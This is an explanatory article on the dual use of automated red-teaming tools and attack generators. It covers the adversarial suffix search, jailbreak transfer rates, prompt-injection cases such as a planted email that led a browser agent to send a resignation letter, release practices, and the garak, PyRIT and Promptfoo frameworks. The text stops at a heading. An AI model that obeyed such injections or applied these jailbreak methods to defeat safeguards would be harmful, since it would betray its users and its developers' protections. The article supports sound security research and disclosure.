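# Dual use of automated red-teaming tools and attack generators

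## How attack generators work and why they serve both sides

Automated red-teaming is the use of software, often another AI model, to search for inputs that make an AI model fail. The term comes from the US armed forces, which in the 1960s called the group that played the Soviet Union the "red team", and it later spread to computer security and then AI. The most important failures come from jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, gives a model to get help its safeguards should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, that diverts it from its user's task, and the user is usually the victim.

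An attack generator is a program or model that produces inputs meant to exploit weaknesses in an AI system. Developers run attack generators to find these weaknesses and fix them. The tools are dual-use because anyone else who obtains the generator or its results can exploit the same weaknesses.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write half a million questions for a large DeepMind chatbot, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. Earlier efforts had mostly relied on people to write such tests. The researchers also warned that outsiders could use the method to attack commercial models automatically and at scale.

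### The loop

An attack generator starts from a goal, often a harmful request that the target should refuse. Researchers tend to take these requests from shared lists. Among the 76 red-teaming papers that *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed, the most reused list was a set of 520 requests published in 2023. The generator proposes an input, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the generator uses the score to revise the input. This cycle repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the common framework of the AI-driven systems it surveys. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) fits human red-teamers into much the same loop.

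An attack generator uses the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next, so a graded score helps more than a pass or fail. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit when the target took the planted action but got its details wrong, which let the generator distinguish near misses from complete failures.

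Judges are the weak part of the loop. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and found AI judges in more than half of them. None had built-in provision for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the judges were. The choice of judge can change results considerably. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model against an attack generator until almost none of the test prompts drew an unsafe reply, according to the same judge they had used in training. Two other judges scored the same models and found higher rates of unsafe replies, although the model kept its lead over its closest rival. Such errors matter more for developers than for attackers, because an attacker can read the reply and discard a false success, while a developer who trusts a falsely low rate ships a vulnerable product.

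### Three families of tool

Red-teaming tools differ in how they propose and revise, and those differences decide what a person needs in order to run them.

Search guided by a model's internals needs white-box access, meaning the attacker can inspect the model's weights, the numbers set by its training. A program can then calculate which small changes to an input would make a forbidden answer more likely, apply the best one and repeat. The greedy coordinate gradient method of 2023 works this way and uses about a quarter of a million queries for one short string, based on figures from Nasr and colleagues. In 2025 they judged such methods still unreliable and recommended attacks that work directly on text.

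An outsider can run this kind of search only on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. To attack a closed product, the outsider develops the attack on a surrogate model and then tries it on the product. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model or product other than the one on which it was developed. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their search on one open-weight surrogate and tried the resulting attacks on other models, with success that varied by target. The attacks tuned for the highest success on the surrogate transferred less well than a second set selected for sensitivity to small changes. The researchers suggest that the first set had overfitted to the surrogate's peculiarities.

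An attacker model that rewrites prompts after reading replies needs only black-box access, meaning it sees the target's replies and nothing else. Some teams instruct a general-purpose model to attack. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, describes a 2026 experiment in which off-the-shelf reasoning models tried to jailbreak other models through conversation, with an overall success rate of 97.14%. Other teams train a dedicated attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards prompts that work and can work with only a yes or no from the target. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which learned to write attacks for new goals described in ordinary language.

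The attackers in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments were general-purpose models, working in groups that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The researchers kept the setup the same and swapped in stronger models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, the group succeeded within 150 queries in 58% of scenarios, averaged over seven target models. With Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded in 77%. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most robust target. It withstood every attack from the three weaker Gemini models, but attackers running Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against it in 13% of scenarios. The planted instructions asked only for harmless off-task actions, and the researchers had switched off the defenses that surround Google's models in its products, so these figures apply only to the models without those defenses. The results still matter for deciding whether to release red-teaming tools,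 because much of an attack generator's strength comes from the general-purpose model inside it, and that model improves whether or not anyone publishes a tool.

The simplest attack generators run libraries of known attacks in bulk. A fixed list does not strictly generate anything, but many people encounter automated red-teaming in this form. CSET's typical example is garak, an open-source scanner that sends stored prompts to a model and reports how many got through. CSET contrasts such tools with PyRIT, which can use an AI model to attack the target. A library takes little skill to use and requires no access beyond the ability to send messages. But it becomes outdated, so a developer who tests only against a library learns how the model handles older attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, with methods adapted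 to each. Most then failed in more than 90% of cases. Two defenses that had let through as few as 1% of the stored attacks in a standard test set let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power, so the result shows that the defenses can be broken but is weaker evidence of how many people could break them.

Many systems combine the families, and a test of one such system measured unusually directly how much a published library helps an attacker. Kurakin and colleagues ran their swarm against Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without a ready-made library of strategies that had worked before. They measured success as the share of scenarios broken within 150 queries.

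| Attacker | No library | Ready-made library | Library built up during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The ready-made library tripled the weaker attacker's success but barely helped the stronger one. Both did better still when they could record what worked as they went. If the pattern holds elsewhere, publishing a collection of attacks mainly helps people with weak tools, since those with strong tools can make their own.

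### One output, two uses

Defenders use successful attacks as training data. OpenAI describes the full cycle in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent that operates its web browser. The company trained an attacker model to write prompt injections and try each one on a simulated copy of the agent before settling on a final version. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked and released it to all Atlas users. Yu and colleagues go further by training the attacker and defender in alternation. They also replay successful attacks from an archive, because a model trained only on the newest attacks can lose its resistance to older ones.

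The prompt injection that OpenAI turned into a training example would have worked just as well in a real inbox. An attacker would only have had to send it, whereas a developer has to retrain the model, check that it still answers harmless requests and release the new version. Until that release, a generated attack is worth more to an attacker than to the developer, so it matters a great deal who has access to it.

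Perez and colleagues described the asymmetries between outside attackers and developers in 2022, and their list has held up fairly well. Outsiders have three advantages. They need only one attack to succeed, while the developer has to defend against all of them. They may look for a kind of harm that the developer never thought to test. And attacks developed on one model often work on another. The first advantage grows with the number of queries. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the query limit from 150 to 320, their strongest attacker's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13% of scenarios to 34%.

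Developers have four advantages over outside attackers: unlimited queries, fuller access to the model, private knowledge of how it was built, and the chance to go first. Some of these matter less than they seem to. Query limits hamper a search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries, but they barely affect one that needs 320. OpenAI says its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, a form of access outside users never have, and calls this an "asymmetric advantage". Kurakin and colleagues tested the same kind of access with a mid-strength attacker on four Gemini models. It raised the success rate by 2 to 12 percentage points, which was less than the gain from using a stronger attacker.

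A defender's most important advantage is being able to run an attack generator before attackers do, but this depends on being able to patch the model. A company that hosts its model can replace it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot update copies that people have already downloaded, so an attack on those copies keeps working for as long as anyone runs them.

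### What there is to release

A project that builds a red-teaming tool produces at least six things that could be released, and they carry different risks. People argue about whether to release the tool as though it were a single object.

| Item | What an outsider gains | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | A description to rebuild from | Skill, time and computing power |
| The code | A tool to run | The strength of the model that drives it |
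| A trained attacker model | The product of costly training, ready to use | Changes in the targets since the training |
| The successful attacks | Inputs to copy and send | A patch to the target |
| The harmful replies | The dangerous content itself | The accuracy of the content |
| The aggregate scores | A hint as to which models are weak | The lack of any method for attacking them |

The most complete output of a red-teaming tool, CSET notes, is a log that pairs every prompt with the model's response. Someone who shares the raw log only to warn others about a jailbreak may therefore also disclose the chemistry information that the jailbreak elicited. Sharing only aggregate scores avoids this, but outsiders cannot check them, which matters when an unreliable AI judge produced the scores.

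Researchers already decide separately which of these items to release. In 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 attacks written by paid crowdworkers. The accompanying paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), says that the company's own staff had found successful types of attack that the dataset lacks. Wu and colleagues released their code and aggregate scores but withheld the generated prompts, the attack records and the trained models. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of AI-written software exploits, published anonymized outcomes but withheld the exploits and full transcripts. It acknowledges that other researchers therefore cannot fully rerun the work.

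Holding back one item protects little if the published items are enough to recreate it. Wu and colleagues built their generator by fine-tuning an open-weight model on about 100,000 examples from public jailbreak collections, and their paper explains how, so a competent team could make something similar. Rebuilding the model takes time and money, so withholding the finished version will stop only some people.

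### Four ways to release

An open release lets anyone download the item. A gated release requires people to apply, prove who they are or sign an agreement first. A partial release publishes some items, or redacted versions of them, and holds back the rest. Internal-only use keeps everything inside the organization, as OpenAI does with its attack model GPT-Red.

One project can release different materials under different levels of access. Yu and colleagues published their training code, the hardened defender model, and a redacted archive of attacks. They share the full archive with people who sign an agreement not to misuse it, and they keep the attacker model private. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) describes an attack in detail but gives the code only to qualified researchers, on the grounds that public code would make the attack much easier to repeat at scale. The paper defends publishing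 the idea by arguing that developers cannot test defenses against a weakness they do not know about.

Coordinated disclosure concerns timing and can precede any of the four. Researchers tell the affected developer first and publish after an agreed period for a fix. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* reports that its researchers informed the affected companies before publication.

Few rules govern what red-teamers release. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to describe their safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse and suggests usage guidelines or restricted access, but it requires only a good-faith effort. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) calls for controls on information, strict access protocols and responsible disclosure. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by companies, in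 *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found no common standard for reporting. Examples of harmful behavior were public for only three of the six. They suggest that organizations may withhold examples to avoid inspiring attackers, but this also leaves outsiders unable to tell which harms anyone tested for.

Secrecy also hurts defenders. According to Kurakin and colleagues, almost nobody can rerun the strongest prompt-injection attackers when a new model comes out, because most research teams withhold the code or the attacker model for fear of misuse. The one open attacker they could reproduce broke 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's product defenses switched on, while their own, driven by an open-weight model, broke 6. A developer who relied on the public tool would have underestimated the model's vulnerability. An attacker who had the better method could have run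 it with a freely downloadable model and would not have needed the public tool.

### Five questions for any release

How much harm a particular release can do, and whether anyone can limit it afterward, turns on five questions.

1. How much uplift does it give? Uplift is what a tool or finding lets an attacker do beyond what existing means already allow. The right comparison is with a capable general-purpose model and the published literature, which together already give an attacker a good deal.
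2. What access does the attack need? An attack that needs a model's weights threatens open-weight models directly and closed products only through a surrogate. One that needs only replies is open to any customer.
3. Does it transfer? Success on a research model may not carry over to a deployed product, which often has a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones.
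4. Can the developer patch it? A hosted product can change within days. Blocking one published string is also much easier than removing the weakness that let a generator find it, since the generator can go back and look for another.
5. Can anyone reverse the release? The owner of a gated archive can stop admitting people, and a company can shut down a service it hosts. Nobody can recall a file that strangers have already copied, or an idea they have already read.

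## The 2023 suffix attack and how far its attacks transfer

In July 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI published greedy coordinate gradient, an attack generator that anyone could run on an open-weight model (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). Some of its attacks also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, although the generator had not used those products' weights. Later papers still use the method as a baseline. The paper reports success rates for chatbots from early 2023, and this kind of attack usually does much worse on newer models, though not always.

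### How the search works

The attack leaves a harmful request as it is and adds a string of tokens after it. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The added string, called an adversarial suffix, mostly looks like gibberish. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *y* a compliant opening to the reply, the search tries to

choose *s* to maximize P(*y* | *x* followed by *s*)

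where P is the probability that the model begins its reply with *y*. Zou and colleagues aimed at the opening because a model that has started to comply tends to go on and answer. They also made the opening restate the request. A bare "sure" would have left a loophole, since a suffix could earn it by changing the subject to something harmless.

A program can adjust the pixels of an image by tiny amounts, but it has to swap tokens whole, and testing every possible swap would take far too long. The search therefore uses the model's gradient, a calculation of how the probability would respond to small changes in the input, to shortlist promising swaps. It tests a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the best one and starts again. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way but chose one position in the suffix beforehand and tested swaps only there. When the task was to make Vicuna-7B,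 an open-weight chatbot, produce an exact harmful string, considering every position raised the success rate from 25% of the strings to 88%.

The researchers wanted a universal jailbreak that would work across a wide range of harmful requests. They optimized a single suffix against 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A suffix built this way on Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of 100 new requests to the same model. One built on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's more heavily safety-trained model, worked on 84%. For attacks meant to transfer to other models, they optimized against two sizes of Vicuna at once and, for one suffix, also against two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight model.

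### What transferred in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested these suffixes on five commercial models with 388 requests not used in the search. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
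| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked, one of which was a chain of the other three. PaLM 2's figures are generous because the researchers sampled eight replies from it each time and needed only one to comply. Another passage in the paper gives different figures for its best results, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. A success meant that the model made a reasonable attempt at the task. How much uplift an attacker gets depends on whether the model's instructions would work in practice, which this measure doesn't show.

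The paper also shows harmful replies from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, although the Claude 2 example needed some manual preparation in addition to the suffix. Claude's chat website, unlike its API, appeared to run a content filter on incoming messages, and the researchers thought this might have made their attacks less successful.

### The decision to publish everything

Before publication, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They then released the search code. According to *LLM Attacks*, a copy of the project's README file on Ecosyste.ms, the code carried the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse and modify it, and a faster, easier-to-use version called nanoGCG followed in August 2024. The paper avoids quoting complete suffixes, but the project's website included working ones.

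Zou and colleagues expected the published strings to stop working after a while, since the companies knew about them. When the paper was new, Willison tried one on ChatGPT and reported in his blog post *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that it still worked as described. Even if the companies blocked those strings, people could use the generator to find new ones, and the researchers said they did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

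"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" defended full disclosure on the grounds that the technique was simple, that similar ones were already in print, and that any dedicated team would have found it. The paper described the added harm as small for now, because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, but predicted that it would grow as people let models take actions on their own.

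The point about hand-written jailbreaks is persuasive. In 2023 a person who wanted a forbidden answer from a chatbot could copy a readable prompt that someone else had written, and a gibberish suffix added little to that. The claim that anyone would have found the method is harder to square with the rest of the paper, which reports that earlier automated attacks had mostly failed. The researchers say nobody had managed this sooner because earlier work concentrated on text classifiers, where fooling a model with gibberish proves nothing. If so, the earlier work lacked interest in the problem rather than skill, and their argument survives. But the argument is about one method in 2023, and would not automatically cover a generator that took much more expertise to build.

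### Why attacks transfer at all

Zou and colleagues suspected that shared training data explained much of the pattern in their results. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, the commercial model that complied most often. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copies. This explanation does not account for Claude 1 or PaLM 2, which had no such link to Vicuna but still complied with about half and two-thirds of the requests, respectively. For these, the researchers offered the less specific idea that models trained on similar text may learn similar exploitable features.

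Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested that looser idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and scored ten replies to each. They also measured how similar each pair of models was internally, by checking whether both represented the same harmless prompts as close neighbors. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model tended to work on similar models too. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, but no highly similar pair had poor transfer.

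This correlation could have another cause, so Angell and colleagues tried making models more alike. They trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests, mixing in a few of the first model's own refusals to preserve its safety behavior. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated. Zou and colleagues had proposed much the same experiment for Claude and GPT-4. Angell and colleagues ran it only between open-weight models, so the size of the effect on a commercial product is still unclear. If the effect carries over, a developer cannot prevent it by withholding dangerous answers, because ordinary replies, which any customer can collect, are enough to build a better surrogate.

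In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models to find out why suffixes transfer. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding the pattern makes a model refuse, and subtracting it makes the model comply. Ball and colleagues built 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open-weight models and found that the ones that carried over to new requests pushed the model's activity strongly away from refusal. Similarity in meaning between requests hardly mattered. When the researchers changed the search to reward that push, the share of request and suffix pairs that succeeded on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it suggests that the push itself helps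 suffixes succeed.

Most of this evidence is about transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked on Qwen 2.5 far more often than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2.

Longer optimization does not reliably produce more transferable attacks. In one search by Zou and colleagues, success on commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the suffix kept improving on the models used to build it. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern in transfer between requests. Among 15 suffixes, those scored as failures during the search worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those scored as successes. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the overfitting that Wu and colleagues suspected in their own surrogate.

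### Where transfer breaks down

The strongest early challenge came from Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They rebuilt suffixes with the same combinations of source models that Zou and colleagues had used and tested them on 13 open-weight models. The suffixes transferred inconsistently. They produced no additional harmful replies, on average, from Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

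The developers of the resistant models had all trained them for safety with preference optimization, which teaches a model from judgments about which of two replies is better. Models trained only to imitate good replies, such as Vicuna, refused plain harmful requests, but suffixes easily overcame their refusals. The 2023 experiments had therefore used mostly this more vulnerable kind of open-weight model, both to develop attacks and to test them.

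Meade and colleagues reproduced the high rate on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put limited weight on either result because OpenAI could have patched the models without announcing it. The two studies also judged replies differently. Zou and colleagues' code looked for typical refusal phrases, which a harmless reply can also lack, whereas Meade and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognize harmful content. Meade and colleagues conclude, more narrowly than their title suggests, that the method does not reliably find transferable suffixes, even with up to 24 hours of computing for each one. They do not deny that such suffixes exist.

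Suffixes can fail to transfer even to a modified copy of the same model. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that worked well on the original model had no success on versions customized with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. But customization may not be reliable protection. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal activity of the original Llama 2 model to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would carry over to a customized descendant. An attacker could use such predictions to discard weak candidates before sending anything.

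### Measurements on newer models

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2023 suffix attack as succeeding on 12.5% of test requests against GPT-4o and 3.0% against Claude 3.5. The paper's own attack, which uses a language model to write readable prompts, succeeded on 99.5% and 96.0%. The two attacks differ in more than style, since the newer one generates at least a thousand candidates for each request. Still, the comparison makes it hard to read the low figures for suffixes as evidence that the models were safe, rather than resistant to one kind of attack.

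Attacks generated by a different method also transferred. Because rate limits and cost made it impractical to test every candidate on the commercial models, Hu and colleagues first screened the candidates on Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight surrogate. They kept the ones that succeeded every time and found that most of these worked on the intended target.

Other papers find that suffix attacks still transfer. *SlotGCG* (2026), which varies where the extra tokens go, reports that attacks built on Vicuna-7B transferred to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro at rates similar to or above those of 2023. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes collected from three open-weight models and reports success on nearly every test request to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the plain 2023 method succeeded on only 21% to 43% on three older open-weight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already the easiest commercial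 target in 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current products. The *SlotGCG* result is harder to dismiss. It conflicts with the low GPT-4o figure from Hu and colleagues, though differences in judging and in the choice of surrogate may explain some of the gap. Attacks from Claudini, a system in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, have reportedly transferred too.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran the clearest recent test of a surrogate in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used the gradient search on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write instructions meant to hijack an AI agent handling email, payments or messages. They tested other models only on scenarios where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B, which favors transfer. The injections succeeded in 22% to 36% of runs on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5,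 GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, injections built to work across many tasks succeeded in 7.7% of runs.

Those low rates partly reflect how robust the targets were. Hofer and colleagues succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs even when they attacked GPT-5 directly, with an attacker model that could read its replies and revise. The results within the Qwen family suggest a risk for any company that gives away a small model and sells access to a larger relative, because attackers may be able to use the small model as a good surrogate for the larger one. This does not always work, since Meade and colleagues failed to transfer suffixes between two sizes of Llama 2.

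How well an attack transfers can depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studied attacks that hide in an AI agent's long-term memory until a later conversation triggers them. It tested attacks written for GPT-5-mini, then reused them unchanged on GPT-5, with no defenses in place. With a memory system that retrieves relevant passages from past material, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. With a different memory system, Mem0, it fell from 85% to zero. Both comparisons used the same two models, so there is no single transfer rate from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.

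Attacks written by people follow a related pattern. In a competition in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models acting as agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. The asymmetry that Ball and colleagues saw in transfer between two small models therefore seems to hold more widely. This makes an attack that broke a robust model riskier to publish than one that broke a fragile model. The organizers of a later competition followed this logic when they released 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed to transfer to any closed model.

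That later competition covered 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the full conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the researchers treat these figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. All of these agent tests used simulated settings. Published attacks on live products are much rarer. One example is the attack on a working vending agent by GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attack model.

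### Why a low rate can still matter

Suppose that each attack transfers with probability *p* and that an attacker tries *n* of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attack has an independent 5% chance of transferring, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Fourteen attacks give slightly better than even odds. An attack generator can easily produce 50 candidates, so on this assumption a product that stops 95% of attacks gives little protection against a persistent attacker. When the organizers of the 2025 competition replayed a selection of the strongest attacks, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after a single query, and in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 queries.

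Real attempts violate the formula's assumption of independence. If attacks on a model always succeeded for 5% of requests and never for the other 95%, the average success rate would also be 5%, but 50 attempts at a request from the second group would all fail. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. Ball and colleagues found that successes clustered on certain requests and certain suffixes. Attacks from one generator also tend to exploit the same weakness, so when one fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

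The 2023 results already showed that different suffixes tended to work on the same requests to GPT-4. The best short Vicuna suffix worked on 34.5% of requests, the suffix built with Guanaco on 29.1%, and the long chained suffix on 24.2%. If their successes had been independent, at least one of the three would have worked on about 65% of requests. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix included.

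In a newer example, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker model against GPT-5.6-Terra and then, without further training, used it to write prompt injections for the more robust GPT-5.6-Sol. The last column below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Tasks | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 7.9% | 16.7% | 56% |
| Daily life | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3% |
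| Shopping | 0.7% | 3.3% | 7% |
| All | 2.9% | 7.3% | 25% |

The formula comes close for daily-life tasks, but for GitHub tasks, where the attacker did best, it predicts more than three times the real figure. Scaling up a published average can therefore mislead badly. Hofer and colleagues' direct attacks on GPT-5 show a similar problem. Two versions succeeded in 4.5% and 4.7% of runs, but over four separate searches one broke about 14% of the scenarios at least once and the other broke 30%. Anyone publishing a transfer rate should also report the share of scenarios broken at least once.

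The formula can also err in the other direction, because it assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from failures does better on later attempts. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker's success rate over ten attempts rose from 6.1% to 45.0% during training against GPT-5.6-Terra. It later reached 7.3% on GPT-5.6-Sol, slightly above its starting rate on Terra. A few transferred successes may therefore be enough to start training against a new target, if the attacker can afford the queries.

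For some attackers, it hardly matters whether successes are independent. A person who wants one particular answer from a chatbot needs that request to succeed, but someone who plants a prompt injection in a thousand inboxes does not care whose agent obeys it. At a 5% success rate, the expected number of victims is 50 however the successes cluster, unless the developer notices and patches the agent partway through.

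The formula leaves out account monitoring, which makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. Failed jailbreaks show up as suspicious requests from one account, which the company can slow down or close. If it closes the account after ten failures, an attacker with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of getting through first, instead of 92%. If each failure instead carries a one-in-ten risk of closure and the attacker keeps trying until then, the chance of ever succeeding is about 34%. These figures are illustrative, and real detection rates are not public. An attacker can also open new accounts, but each one takes effort and may cost money.

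A good surrogate weakens this defense because the attacker can test candidates on it privately and send only the most promising ones to the target, as Hu and colleagues did to reduce costs. Monitoring also helps less against prompt injection, because the suspicious text arrives through the victim's account and the attacker may not have one. It cannot protect an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, where there is no account to close and no limit on attempts.

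## The open-source frameworks garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

The code that Zou and colleagues released in 2023 ran one kind of attack, while garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo each bundle many attacks with software that sends them to a model and scores the replies. All three are free and open source, and companies use them to test AI products before release. Many of the attacks come from published work, so the debate over releasing these tools is largely about how much easier they make it to run known attacks.

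### What each tool does

Garak is a vulnerability scanner backed by the chipmaker NVIDIA. A user points it at a model or an application, and it runs a library of probes, each testing for one type of weakness, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection or leaks of training data. Detectors then check the replies. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, garak collects five replies per prompt by default. It reports a failure rate for each probe and logs the successful attempts. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project's page on the Python package index. The current version includes adaptive probes, which adjust to the target, although CSET treated garak as a program that sends stored prompts.

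PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts that Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote for its own tests. The company released it in February 2024. It provides connections to targets, collections of harmful requests, converters that reword or encode those requests, scorers, and attack strategies that combine these components. Its distinctive use is the multi-turn attack, which spreads an attempt over several messages and adjusts each one to the target's last reply. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the current version, 1.2.1, combines the programming framework with a command-line scanner and a graphical interface. Some uses therefore no longer require programming.

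Promptfoo tests whole applications, such as a customer-service chatbot, rather than bare models. The developer describes what the application is for, and Promptfoo generates attacks to suit it. It also runs ordinary quality tests, such as comparing two models on one task. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company behind Promptfoo in 2024 and agreed in March 2026 to sell the company to OpenAI. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, and the project's GitHub page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

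| Tool | Main use | Maintainer | License | Usage figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Scanning for known weaknesses | NVIDIA and volunteers | Apache 2.0 | About 10,000 GitHub stars (2026) |
| PyRIT | Building multi-turn attacks | Microsoft and volunteers | MIT | 3,400 GitHub stars (February 2026) |
| Promptfoo | Testing applications | OpenAI | MIT | 130,000 monthly users (March 2026) |

The star counts come from Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* and from AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools. A star is a bookmark, so these figures show interest rather than use. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says Microsoft and other model developers use PyRIT extensively. The Promptfoo figure comes from Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, which also reports more than 350,000 developers who had ever used the program and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500.

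### What the licenses and terms restrict

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses let anyone use, copy and modify the software for any purpose. Neither license requires users to own the system they attack or have its owner's permission.

Promptfoo's MIT-licensed code is a working program, but it includes only part of the attack generator. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, the tests for harmful content and bias, several security tests and a number of the attack methods run only on the company's servers. The company collects the user's email address when its servers write the tests, and it tracks consent for the harmful-content tests. Large customers can buy a version that runs everything inside their own network.

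Some of these restrictions withhold very little. Anyone can get one of the server-only methods, the 2023 greedy coordinate gradient search, from its inventors under an MIT license. Promptfoo also caps the requests that users of the free version can send to a target, even when they supply their own models. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* justifies the cap as a way to share the service fairly and doesn't mention misuse. Because Promptfoo's license lets anyone alter the code, limits are hardest to remove when the work runs on the company's own servers.

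OpenAI also sells red-teaming as a managed service under stricter terms. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorization to test. But *Red teaming*, the OpenAI page that sets out this rule, recommends Promptfoo to people who want an open-source tool.

The tightest restrictions come from the companies that host the models being tested. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, bans red-teaming without prior approval because, it says, most of those developers' terms do not support it. Under OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* policy, applicants describe their research, the models they want to test and the techniques they plan to use. Approval generally takes five business days, and people who test without it risk losing their accounts. Such a rule mostly burdens honest testers, since attackers can ignore it until someone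 notices.

### Testing the case for openness

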